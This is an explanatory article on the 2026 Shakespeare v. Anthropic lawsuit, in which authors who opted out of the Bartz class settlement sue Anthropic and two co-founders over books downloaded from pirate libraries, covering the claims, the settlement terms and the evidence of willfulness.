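# The 2026 lawsuit by more than 100 authors against Anthropic over pirated books (Shakespeare v. Anthropic)

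## The lawsuit, the parties and the law involved

*Shakespeare et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* (the Shakespeare suit) is a copyright case in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. One hundred plaintiffs, most of them authors, filed it on 17 June 2026 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, and two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Benjamin Mann, a member of the technical staff. The plaintiffs accuse all three of taking their books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of the plaintiffs had opted out of the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which covers the same downloads and pays about $3,000 per book. They are now asking for up to $150,000 per book.

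The suit is named after its first plaintiff, Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist who studies disability and is suing over one book, *Disability Rights and Wrongs Revisited*. The other plaintiffs include Nolan Bushnell, who co-founded the video game company Atari; Laura Esquivel, the Mexican novelist who wrote *Like Water for Chocolate*; Zachary Sklar, who shared an Oscar nomination for the screenplay of *JFK*; and Donna Barba Higuera, who won the Newbery Medal for children's literature. Most of the rest are less famous working writers, some of whom have far more money at stake than the better-known plaintiffs. *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026) lists 23 novels by Kiki Swinson, a writer of urban fiction, who could in theory collect $3.45 million, compared with a maximum of $150,000 for Shakespeare.

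The lawyers announced the case as one by "more than 100 authors". The complaint lists exactly 100 plaintiffs, and eight of those are not living people. Six are companies, several of them an author's own business, and two are the estates of the lawyers William Kunstler and Michael Ratner. The announcement, distributed by EIN Presswire as *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), also overstates how many plaintiffs had opted out of the Bartz settlement. It says all of them had, but in the complaint the lawyers admit that two, Esquivel and Jordi Castells, had missed the deadline and were still asking the Bartz court to let them leave. Until the court agreed, Esquivel's only claim was that Anthropic had passed copies of her books on to other people.

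James Bartolomei of the Duncan Firm in Little Rock, Arkansas, leads the legal team with three California lawyers, Stephen Doniger, Adam Gafni and Michael Manapol. They filed the suit a few weeks after Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for selling its shares to the public. Bartolomei connected the two in the release, saying investors deserved to know whether "unresolved copyright exposure" weighed on the company's valuation.

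The plaintiffs mainly want money. They ask for statutory damages, which a judge or jury sets per book within legal limits and which require no proof of actual loss. They reserve the right to seek their actual losses plus Anthropic's profits from the infringement instead. They also want a permanent injunction against further infringement, the court-supervised destruction of every infringing copy (with a sworn report on how Anthropic did it), legal fees, interest, and a jury trial. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals and scams, also mentions damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, but the list of demands at the end of the complaint does not include them.

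### What the authors are suing over

A language model such as Claude learns by predicting text across billions of words. Most writing on the web is short and unedited, while a book develops a story or subject over hundreds of pages and has usually been edited. The researchers who built The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, wrote that books are "invaluable for long-range context modeling research and coherent storytelling". The Shakespeare plaintiffs quote this line against Anthropic, stressing that the researchers got their books from a pirate collection and said so. Six other authors who left the Bartz settlement, including the journalist John Carreyrou, call high-quality books the "gold standard" of training data in their suit against six AI companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors file new lawsuit against AI companies seeking more money*.

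The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic took books from three pirate sources. In January or February 2021, they say, Mann downloaded Books3, the part of The Pile that holds about 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library (a site that offers copyrighted books without permission). In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company kept the files in what the plaintiffs call a "central library", a permanent store that staff could use whether or not a book was ever used to train a model.

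News reports have mostly turned the lawsuit into a case about training. For example, ThePrint's *100 authors sue Anthropic for pirating books, demand $75 million* (2026), which relays a New York Post story, says Anthropic "allegedly used over 500 pirated books for its AI models". *Anthropic Sued for $75 Million Over Use of Pirated Books* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the same account.

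The plaintiffs object to Anthropic's taking of the books. In the fourth paragraph of the complaint, they call any later use of the books for training "irrelevant" and add that it would not be fair use anyway. On their theory, the infringement was complete once the files reached Anthropic's machines, and they would have the same claim even if Anthropic had never trained a model on the books.

The training angle in the press came from the plaintiffs' own lawyers. The first allegation they describe in the release is the "deliberate use of pirated books as training data", and training also comes up repeatedly in the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that Claude learned from a mass of copyrighted books, that Anthropic's copying hurt a growing market for training licenses, and that people now use Claude to write books that compete with theirs. These allegations support their case on motive and harm.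 But the original complaint contains only one legal claim, direct copyright infringement, which they base on downloading, copying and distributing.

The likely reason is a ruling in Bartz, the case they left. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but he refused to excuse a permanent library of pirated copies. Authors who sue over the library can rely on the part of the decision that Anthropic lost, and the plaintiffs cite that part repeatedly.

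The number of books has also moved around. On the day of filing the lawyers counted "nearly 500" registered works. The newspapers wrote "over 500", and their figure of $75 million is what 500 books would bring at $150,000 each. By October the suit had 102 plaintiffs and 875 works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026). (PayAuthors summarizes filings in AI copyright cases and links to them, but it also sells services to authors, so it has an interest in the subject.)

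The number of works in the case grew by at least 375, although the number of plaintiffs rose by only two. New plaintiffs joined in August, and a prolific one could account for a good part of the increase. The original plaintiffs could also have added titles, since they reserved the right in the complaint to add works after seeing what Anthropic hands over. Some had already started. The novelist Brenda L. Thomas claims one book in the ordinary way and eleven more that are missing from the Works List, the list of about 482,000 books that the Bartz settlement covers. She claims those eleven "upon information and belief", which means she thinks the claim is true but cannot yet document it. The current total is 875 works, and the $75 million reported in headlines is based on an earlier version of the case.

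### The law the case turns on

US law gives the copyright owner of a book several separate rights, including the exclusive rights to copy it and to distribute copies to the public. Somebody who photocopies a novel and puts the pages in a drawer has infringed the first right but not the second, which applies when a copy goes to someone else.

The difference between copying and distributing matters here because Anthropic got the LibGen and PiLiMi files with BitTorrent, a system that cuts files into pieces and has users fetch the pieces from one another. A program downloading a book this way can send out the pieces it already has at the same time. The plaintiffs therefore claim both that Anthropic copied their books and that it distributed them, and the court could accept the first claim and reject the second. But by the plaintiffs' own account, Anthropic got Books3 through an ordinary web download,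 with no swapping of pieces.

An author owns the copyright in a book from the moment of writing it, but registration with the US Copyright Office is close to essential for a lawsuit. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing. The owner of any work, American or foreign, generally has to have registered it before the infringement began in order to claim statutory damages. An author who cannot claim statutory damages has to prove a real loss, and the loss from one pirated copy may be the price of one paperback (the plaintiffs would add lost license fees). This is why the lawyers repeat for one plaintiff after another that registration came "prior to Defendants' infringement". The maximum statutory award of $150,000 per work is available only if the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew what it was doing or recklessly ignored the owner's rights.

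Anthropic can escape liability for copying if the copying was fair use, an exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts decide it case by case, on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it was commercial and whether it made something new out of the work;
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a table of facts;
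- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

No single factor decides fair use, and the party claiming it bears the burden of proof. The plaintiffs already address the factors in their complaint, arguing that Anthropic's purpose was to avoid paying for the books, that the works are expressive, that Anthropic copied them whole, and that each pirated copy replaced a sale. No judge in the Shakespeare suit has weighed these arguments yet.

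The class action explains why there are two sets of lawsuits over the same downloads. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge has to approve this arrangement first. Three authors brought Bartz in August 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and the case came to cover nearly half a million works. In the *Order on Class Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup treated Bartz as a textbook example of a class action because Anthropic's downloading had wronged "the entire class".

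A class settlement binds every member who does not opt out by a deadline. Those who opt out give up the payment but keep the right to sue on their own. Few did so in Bartz. Writer Beware puts the number at 350, compared with claims filed for more than 91 percent of the listed books, and estimates that about a third of the 350 had sued by July. The judge gave the Bartz settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, going by the date in Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

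The Shakespeare plaintiffs filed 100 individual claims in one document rather than a second class action. They did so under a federal rule that lets people sue together when their claims arise from the same events and share a common question. Each plaintiff still has to show ownership of particular books.

### The case so far

The suit began as No. 3:26-cv-5931, and the lawyers named Jon S. Tigar as the judge in their release. It is now No. 5:26-cv-05931 before Judge P. Casey Pitts, who also presides over related suits by other authors and publishers who opted out, including one that Carreyrou's group started and one by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul.

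The plaintiffs then rewrote their complaint. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright litigation, reported the new version on 19 August under the heading *Shakespeare adds more plaintiffs, allegations v. Dario Amodei*. The new complaint adds plaintiffs, further allegations of direct infringement against Amodei, and a second legal claim, contributory infringement, against Amodei and Mann. Contributory infringement means intentionally causing or helping someone else to infringe, so the claim gives the authors another way to try to hold the two men personally liable.

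Anthropic responded with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claims fail in law even if every fact alleged is true. The judge does not decide at this stage whether those facts are true. The company argues that the authors sued too late, that they have no right to sue over some of the books, and that they have described no actual upload. It filed its last brief on the motion on 9 October. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), three plaintiffs had by then withdrawn part of their claims because the copyright registrations were in somebody else's name.

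Ten days later Anthropic asked Judge Pitts to pause discovery about the alleged uploads until he rules on dismissal. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Anthropic argues that investigating the uploads would require subpoenaing unknown BitTorrent users and reconstructing network traffic from 2021 and 2022. Discovery about the downloads would continue during the pause.

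On the same day, 19 October, Judge Pitts fixed the timetable, which PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026) reproduces:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2026 | Hearing on the motion to dismiss and on the motion to pause discovery |
| 15 January 2027 | Last day to amend the complaint or add parties |
| 30 June 2027 | Fact discovery closes |
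| 30 July 2027 | Opening expert reports |
| 30 August 2027 | Rebuttal expert reports |
| 30 September 2027 | Expert discovery closes |
| 29 October 2027 | Last day for dispositive motions, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial |
| 28 March 2028 | Conference to choose a trial date |

Both of Anthropic's motions were still pending when he set these dates, and no later ruling in the suit has surfaced. The nearest decision came in a different case on 4 November, when a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic and Amodei had copied the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers file a revised complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

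A win for Anthropic in December could look much the same. The company is asking for dismissal mostly "with leave to amend", which would let the authors fix the gaps and refile. The January deadline is 29 days after the hearing, so they might have to refile quickly or ask for more time. If their claims survive, a jury is unlikely to hear them before the spring of 2028.

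## The class settlement these authors left

Anthropic has already agreed to pay for the downloads at issue in the Shakespeare suit. The agreement came out of Bartz, which began as a smaller case. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued on 19 August 2024, when the pirate collection they knew about was Books3. Anthropic disclosed the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads months later, just before the main briefs were due, according to the class's lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). Those two collections then became the focus of the case. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but left the LibGen and PiLiMi libraries for a trial, which he had set for 1 December 2025.

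### The class and what it could have cost Anthropic

On 17 July 2025 Alsup allowed the three writers' side to represent everyone who owned the right to copy a book in the LibGen or PiLiMi downloads, provided the book had an ISBN (the standard number publishers give a book) or Amazon's equivalent. The owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions meant every class member could ask for statutory damages.

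Anthropic objected that nobody could reliably work out which books it had downloaded and who owned them. In his certification order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup answered this partly by relying on LibGen's catalog, which an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded while the LibGen books were still downloading. The catalog gives each book's ISBN and a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The lawyers could use the hashes to check which files Anthropic had and the ISBNs to find the copyright registrations. Books3 had much poorer records, so Alsup refused to certify a class for it.

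The ruling exposed Anthropic to very large damages. In opposing certification, the company had estimated damages on the basis of five million different books. At $750 each, the ordinary statutory minimum, that comes to $3.75 billion, and at $150,000 each it comes to $750 billion. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) also puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions. But most of the downloaded books turned out not to qualify for the class. For the 482,460 that did, the range is about $362 million to $72 billion. The lawyers had not finished the list of qualifying books in July 2025, so Anthropic faced trial without knowing how many books it would have to pay for.

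Anthropic asked Alsup for permission to appeal his fair use ruling and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to review the class. It also asked both courts to pause the case. Alsup refused the pause on 11 August. Two weeks later, before the Ninth Circuit had ruled, the two sides signed a settlement with the help of a retired federal judge, Layn Phillips. The settlement meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's fair use ruling. Because it is a trial judge's opinion, Judge Pitts is free to disagree with it in the Shakespeare suit.

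Alsup postponed approval at the first hearing, on 8 September, and sent the lawyers 34 questions. He was worried that the deal was being "shoved down the throat of authors", according to a press report that Currier (2026) reposted on a copyright blog. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September and has since retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, heard objections in May 2026 and approved the settlement on 20 July (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

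### Where the $1.5 billion goes

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest for up to 500,000 books, and $3,000 for each book beyond that. The final Works List has 482,460 books, or about $3,109 per book before costs. Anthropic gets none of the money back if owners fail to claim it. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list.

The class's lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund and later for 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure was a windfall, since it was almost seven times what the lawyers would have charged by the hour. She allowed 3.75 times their hourly bill. Writer Beware reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what this leaves for the owners, not counting interest:

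| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three class representatives | $45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed work | about $3,127 |

The payment after costs is slightly higher than the $3,109 before costs because nobody claimed about 42,000 of the books, and their share goes to those who claimed the rest.

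Many authors will get only half of the payment for their book, because the default for trade and university press books is an even split between author and publisher. Either can ask for a different share if their contract supports it. Educational books have no default, so claimants have to state what their contracts provide. A court-appointed special master settles disputes. Authors who self-published or have taken back their rights keep the full payment.

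The even split made many authors angry. Writer Beware quotes some who objected that publishers were collecting half of the compensation for books they had not written. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and Writer Beware estimates the publisher's half at about $21 million.

Anthropic is paying in four installments. The last $450 million was due by September 2027, or earlier if the company raised enough money. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which made that payment due within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026), a news item from a company that sells writing tools. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments to owners for the week of 23 November. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that these payments have begun,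 at $2,203.56 per work, or about 70 percent of the total.

Two law firms that Martínez-Olguín left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A class member also filed a notice of appeal at the end of August, complaining about the size of the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books.

Anthropic must also destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files and every copy made from them. It has 30 days from the final judgment, or longer if it has a legal duty to preserve the files. The same files are evidence in the suits by authors who opted out, so those suits may delay the destruction, which their plaintiffs are also seeking.

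### What class members gave up

The class members released Anthropic from a fairly narrow set of claims:

- **Books:** only those on the Works List. Owners of other books get no money from the settlement but keep all their claims.
- **Dates:** only what Anthropic did before 25 August 2025.
- **Conduct:** only what Alsup called "past AI inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of books up to the point where a model produces text. Claims about Claude's outputs survive, whatever their date.

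A novelist who accepted the payment can no longer sue Anthropic for downloading her listed book in 2021 or for copying it to train a model in 2023. She can still sue if Claude reproduces passages from the book or if Anthropic pirates it again. Eleven books by Brenda L. Thomas, a Shakespeare plaintiff, were not on the list, so she did not need to opt out to keep her claims over them.

Anthropic also states in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Press coverage often suggests the opposite. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the payment as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. However, Anthropic's statement does not cover Books3 or models that the company never released. Alsup noted in his certification order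 that Anthropic's models had suffered a "performance hit" once it stopped training on pirated copies, so it had evidently trained some models on them.

### How authors opted out

The settlement administrator delivered notices to 506,194 possible class members, who together had an interest in 99.5 percent of the listed books. Owners who wanted to leave the class had to file a request by 9 February 2026, a deadline the court had extended from 29 January. Those who left could rejoin until 9 March.

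One owner's opt-out removed the book from the settlement for all of its owners. If either the author or the publisher left, the other could not collect their half of the payment. The rule follows from Alsup's decision to allow only one recovery per book, since otherwise Anthropic might pay a publisher through the settlement and then pay the author again after a trial. The rule has already caused friction. According to Writer Beware, Wiley told Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, an author who opted out, that it had filed a claim for his book and that his opt-out had made the claim moot.

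The 350 valid opt-outs that arrived on time covered 1,802 works, less than 0.4 percent of the list.

Another ten requests came in late. A judge can accept a late request for "excusable neglect", which roughly means the person had a good enough reason for missing the deadline. The class's lawyers argued that the schedule had no room for late opt-outs, and Anthropic also tried to block them. Martínez-Olguín refused eight of the ten and allowed two, both from plaintiffs in the Shakespeare suit.

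Laura Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February, one day after the deadline. She and Jordi Castells, her nephew and co-author, spoke to a lawyer two days later. Castells, who said he had never received a notice, filed his request on 16 February. Esquivel had a stroke and filed hers on 30 March. She also told the court that she lives in Mexico, speaks Spanish and could not understand the notice, which she said came without a translation. The ruling lets them both sue over the downloads as well as the alleged sharing of their books.

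The judge was much less sympathetic to Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who asked on 30 June to leave the settlement. The administrator had mailed him three notices, and in April he had written to his publisher about the settlement. She reasoned that letting him out months after the deadline would undermine the deal's finality.

### The objections

People who stayed in the class could object to the terms. The court received 54 objections or comments, some of them supportive, and Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Some objectors wanted more money or lower legal fees. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, license books in the future or credit authors in Claude's answers. She considered these last three demands beyond the scope of the settlement.

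The most substantial objections came from people outside the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Many of them held rights to books without a qualifying US registration, sometimes because a publisher had failed to register the book as it was supposed to. Martínez-Olguín held that people outside the class had no standing to object and noted that they kept their claims. Keeping those claims probably helped them little, since without timely registration they would generally have to prove an actual loss.

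James Bartolomei, who now leads the Shakespeare team, represented two of the objectors. The two objectors called the official notice "a tool of suppression" that steered authors toward settling by obscuring what their claims might be worth. They also complained that important court filings had stayed sealed until 21 January, eight days before the original opt-out deadline. The class's lawyers replied that page six of the notice gives the full range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín agreed with them and added that Alsup's main rulings had been public all along. By then Bartolomei had filed the Shakespeare suit.

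### Whether leaving made sense

The argument for leaving is that a class settlement pays too little for strong claims. A payment of $3,000 is 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement. The group led by John Carreyrou, which left before the Shakespeare plaintiffs sued, argues in its complaint that companies use these deals to extinguish valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates". Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors who spoke to NPR also considered the money small compared with the threat they see from AI companies.

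A flat price also treats all books alike. One objector wanted more for books that Anthropic's models drew on frequently. The class's lawyers answered that equal payment was intended, and that anyone who wanted more could have opted out and sued. Alsup had similarly said, when he certified the class, that an author who thought her loss was unusually serious could leave.

However, the settlement guarantees a payment that a trial might not. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser cite a study of copyright cases in which the most common statutory award was $750 per work, a quarter of the settlement's $3,000. A jury that believed Anthropic had infringed innocently could award as little as $200, and a successful fair use defense would leave the authors with nothing. Even if they won, appeals could delay payment for years. Alsup called $3,000 "a very good settlement for what was done here". He said Anthropic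 could have legally bought a used copy of a book for a dollar and scanned it, so the real damage per book might be $1, $5 or $10.

Some of the risks behind the $3,000 price applied only to the class. The Ninth Circuit could have decertified it, and a court might have found a verdict of many billions unconstitutionally large. The Shakespeare plaintiffs have no class to lose, and the most they could win is tiny by comparison. But they still face the fair use defense and the possibility of a low award, and they must also overcome Anthropic's argument that they sued too late.

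The 91.3 percent claims rate, which the class's lawyers treat as a sign of support for the settlement, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a book counts as claimed when any one of its owners files. On 19 March, with 11 days left to file, owners had claimed only about 54 percent of the list, and the lawyers said they were still expecting claims from some of the largest class members. Four weeks later the total had grown by about 176,000 books, which looks more like big publishers filing in bulk than writers suddenly changing their minds. The low number of opt-outs is also ambiguous, since staying in took no effort. Still, major writers' organizations, including the Authors Guild, backed the settlement, and very few authors left even though outside firms were spending heavily to persuade them to.

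### ClaimsHero

The best known of those firms is ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that recruited authors with the prospect of up to $150,000 per book and no fee unless they won. According to Writer Beware, the firm did not adequately tell authors that signing up also authorized it to opt them out of the settlement, so an author could have given up about $3,000 per book without realizing it.

After the class's lawyers complained to Alsup in late 2025, ClaimsHero had to change its advertising. It also emerged in court that the firm had no litigation experience. Alsup said of the settlement, "I don't see how you can get a better deal". The Authors Guild warned writers about the firm.

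ClaimsHero kept recruiting, and its website has since advertised "up to $750k per work", which would require the maximum award against each of five AI companies. Between February and April 2026 it emailed the Writer Beware post's author at least seven times, saying that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up. Only 350 opt-outs from the Bartz settlement were valid and on time, so most of those who signed up probably cannot sue Anthropic over a listed book, though they may still have claims against other companies.

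ClaimsHero does not represent the Shakespeare plaintiffs. Its partner firms, Freedman Normand Friedland and Stris & Maher, filed the Carreyrou suit. As of July, Writer Beware knew of no other case that ClaimsHero had helped bring.

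## The authors' case

The Shakespeare plaintiffs had much of their evidence before they filed. The lawyers in Bartz had obtained Anthropic's internal messages and questioned Amodei under oath, and some of this material became public when the court unsealed the briefs. The plaintiffs rely on it throughout their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement*. They can also cite the certification order by Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who described the downloads and thought lawyers could prove infringement in "short order". But Alsup was only deciding whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and Anthropic settled before any jury heard the evidence, so the authors will still have to prove whatever the company disputes.

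### The three downloads

Anthropic's earliest pirated books came from Books3. Shawn Presser, a developer who helped build The Pile, announced the collection on Twitter in October 2020 and said it held "all of bibliotik", a private site for sharing pirated books. He suspected that OpenAI was training on all of LibGen, and he wanted to make something comparable. The plaintiffs allege that Mann downloaded Books3, or directed its download, to a machine under his control in January or February 2021. They stress his control of the machine because they want to hold him personally liable.

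Alsup similarly wrote that "a co-founder" downloaded the books to avoid the trouble of paying, hoping they would be useful for training "or for something else". The last phrase helps the authors because it suggests that Anthropic wanted the books for more than training from the start.

The LibGen download followed in June 2021. The plaintiffs say Mann first discussed it with Amodei, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other senior staff. They say Amodei and others approved it, and Mann then torrented at least five million books himself. Alsup again attributed the download to a co-founder, who turned to BitTorrent because the government was shutting down centralized pirate libraries.

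The LibGen files were also more like a library than Books3, which paired each book's extracted text with a filename. Most of the LibGen books were ordinary ebook files, with covers, that anyone at Anthropic could open and read.

In July 2022 Anthropic torrented at least two million more books from PiLiMi, a copy of another pirate site, Z-Library. When the co-founder saw that PiLiMi was ready to download, he messaged colleagues "[J]ust in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic did the download and that Amodei and Mann both authorized and controlled it, but they do not say who ran it.

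According to Alsup's certification order, Anthropic's engineers compared the five million files they already had from LibGen with the seven million on offer from PiLiMi about a month before the PiLiMi download, and then took only the two million they were missing. The plaintiffs could emphasize this more. It makes it hard to present the download as a hasty decision by one employee, and it seems to support the authors' claim that the company was filling the gaps in a collection.

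The three collections overlapped. An expert for Anthropic checked 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each collection. Anthropic may therefore have copied the same novel three times, but the author could collect statutory damages for it only once.

The plaintiffs allege that each of their books was in "Books3 / LibGen / PiLiMi", without saying which. The source matters for the claim that Anthropic passed books on to other people, because Anthropic did not torrent Books3. The source of most of the books is probably easy to find. The Works List covers only LibGen and PiLiMi, so any book on it should have come from at least one of those two, and Anthropic also downloaded catalogs of both.

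### The argument from downloading to liability

The plaintiffs want the court to judge each download separately from what Anthropic later did with the books. Their best support is a passage they quote from Alsup's June 2025 ruling, in which he called pirating a book that is otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the pirate immediately puts the copy to a transformative use and then discards it. If Judge Pitts agrees, Anthropic's victory on training would not help it much, because the infringement would have happened before any training began.

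The plaintiffs overstate how settled the issue is when they call the library copying "an undisputed act of infringement with no plausible defense of any kind". Alsup left the pirated library for a trial that never took place, so Anthropic can raise fair use again before Judge Pitts.

They also argue that keeping the books was a separate use from training. Anthropic had a policy to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book", even one it was not using for training. The plaintiffs say it kept the files in their original format, with no controls on who could open them, and that engineers could browse the books and search the catalog for purposes unrelated to training. On this view, even a ruling that all the training was fair use would not excuse keeping the library.

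The evidence that the library had a purpose apart from training is mixed. Alsup found that researchers sometimes wanted to "search for a book", as they might in any library. But most of the reasons he gave for Anthropic's cataloging concerned its models. The company wanted to remove duplicates, which made a model memorize text and perform worse. It also wanted to see how different kinds of books affected performance, and to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted passages. Anthropic could use these reasons to argue that the library existed for training. The authors have a stronger argument about the books that Anthropic kept after deciding never to train on them again, because it is hard to see how training explains keeping them.

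To show harm, the plaintiffs argue that every pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. The company started buying and scanning books in 2024, after Amodei and the head of training had discussed the cost of buying everything in LibGen. The plaintiffs say this proves that it could have paid from the start. Early in the complaint they say that Anthropic had the money to license books, but later they say that it lacked its rivals' budgets and that acquiring the books legally would have taken "tremendous capital" and probably years. A lack of money would not excuse the copying, though, and it would give Anthropic an obvious motive.

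The plaintiffs also allege that by torrenting LibGen and PiLiMi, Anthropic gave copies of their books to other users, possibly thousands of times. They infer this from how BitTorrent works and do not cite a record of any particular upload.

### What Anthropic's leaders knew

The plaintiffs need evidence of what Anthropic knew because the $150,000 maximum applies only to willful infringement. The evidence they quote most is Amodei's remark that getting books legally would involve a "legal/practice/business slog". They present it as proof that Anthropic knew how to get the books lawfully and chose not to. But in one paragraph they say Amodei used the phrase internally, and in another that he said it in his Bartz deposition. The difference would probably matter to a jury, because an internal message from the time of the downloads would show what he was thinking when he made the decision, while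 testimony years later would be his description of it.

The evidence is strongest for LibGen. According to the plaintiffs, Amodei called the site "sketchy", and Anthropic's "Archive Team" considered it a "blatant violation of copyright". They also allege that Mann had downloaded part of LibGen while he worked at OpenAI, and had talked to Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic, about using it for training. A US court had ordered LibGen to shut down in 2015, and the US Trade Representative had listed it among the world's notorious piracy markets since at least 2016. People who had discussed the site at two companies would find it very difficult to say they thought it was legitimate.

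The plaintiffs have less evidence of what Mann knew when he downloaded Books3 in early 2021. They quote a datasheet for The Pile, which describes Books3 as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works", and a comment in which Presser admitted to a "fear of copyright backlash". But according to the plaintiffs' own footnotes, the datasheet dates from January 2022 and the comment from July 2023, so neither can show what Mann knew at the time. Presser's 2020 announcement is better evidence, because anyone who read it would have learned that the books came from Bibliotik. The plaintiffs would still need to show that Mann had read it or knew the source in some other way.

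The plaintiffs' most serious allegation about Amodei is that he "overruled internal objections" and approved ways of reducing the risk of the BitTorrent downloads. They do not say who objected or why. If documents show that employees warned him the downloads were illegal and he went ahead anyway, this could be the best evidence of willfulness in the case. Objections about something else, such as security, would be much weaker evidence.

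Even very good evidence that the founders knew the books were pirated may not be enough for the higher maximum, because someone can know that a website is illegal and still believe that copying from it to train a model is fair use. The plaintiffs answer that Anthropic at least acted in reckless disregard of their rights, which would also be enough.

### The claims in the two complaints

The original complaint makes a single claim, direct infringement, against all three defendants. The plaintiffs mention the right to make derivative works, such as translations and adaptations, but do not include it in the claim.

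The August amendments, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World summarized them, changed the claims as follows:

| Claim | Original complaint | Amended complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | New allegations against Amodei |
| Contributory infringement | Not included | Amodei and Mann |
| Removing copyright information | Not included | Apparently not included |

The plaintiffs had already said in the original version that Anthropic's uploads contributed to further infringement, but they had not made contributory infringement a separate claim. Music publishers led by Concord made a similar move in the spring, when they dropped their contributory claim against Anthropic and brought it against Amodei and Mann instead. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) attributes the publishers' switch to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, under which a defendant must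 intend the infringement and not merely know about it. Intent may be easier to prove for two people who have left messages and testimony than for a whole company. The approach is still risky, since the lyric claims that a judge dismissed in November were also partly against Amodei.

Writer Beware mentions damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (third row of the table). The act forbids removing copyright management information, such as the title, the author's name or the copyright notice, and provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The original complaint doesn't include a claim for these damages or an allegation that Anthropic removed such information.

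The amended complaint does not seem to have added a claim about copyright information. When Anthropic asked in October to pause parts of discovery, it listed copyright information as an issue in the suit that Carreyrou's group started and in four related cases, according to PayAuthors. In the Shakespeare suit, it asked to pause only the investigation of uploads. The same judge is hearing all of these cases, so it would be easy to attribute a claim to the wrong one.

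In the original complaint, the plaintiffs also say that Anthropic, Amodei and Mann are "separately liable", each for up to $150,000 per work. Read literally, this could triple the maximum award for a book. But the plaintiffs count $150,000 per book only once when they add up what each author could receive, and co-authors would share one award.

### Why they want a jury

Money is the most obvious reason for suing individually, especially for authors with many books. Rebecca Zanetti, a romance and suspense novelist, is suing over 19 books. If all of them were on the Works List, the settlement would have brought about $59,000 before costs, and perhaps half of that after her publishers took their share. Her maximum in the Shakespeare suit is $2.85 million. She could win far less and still be much better off than by staying in the class.

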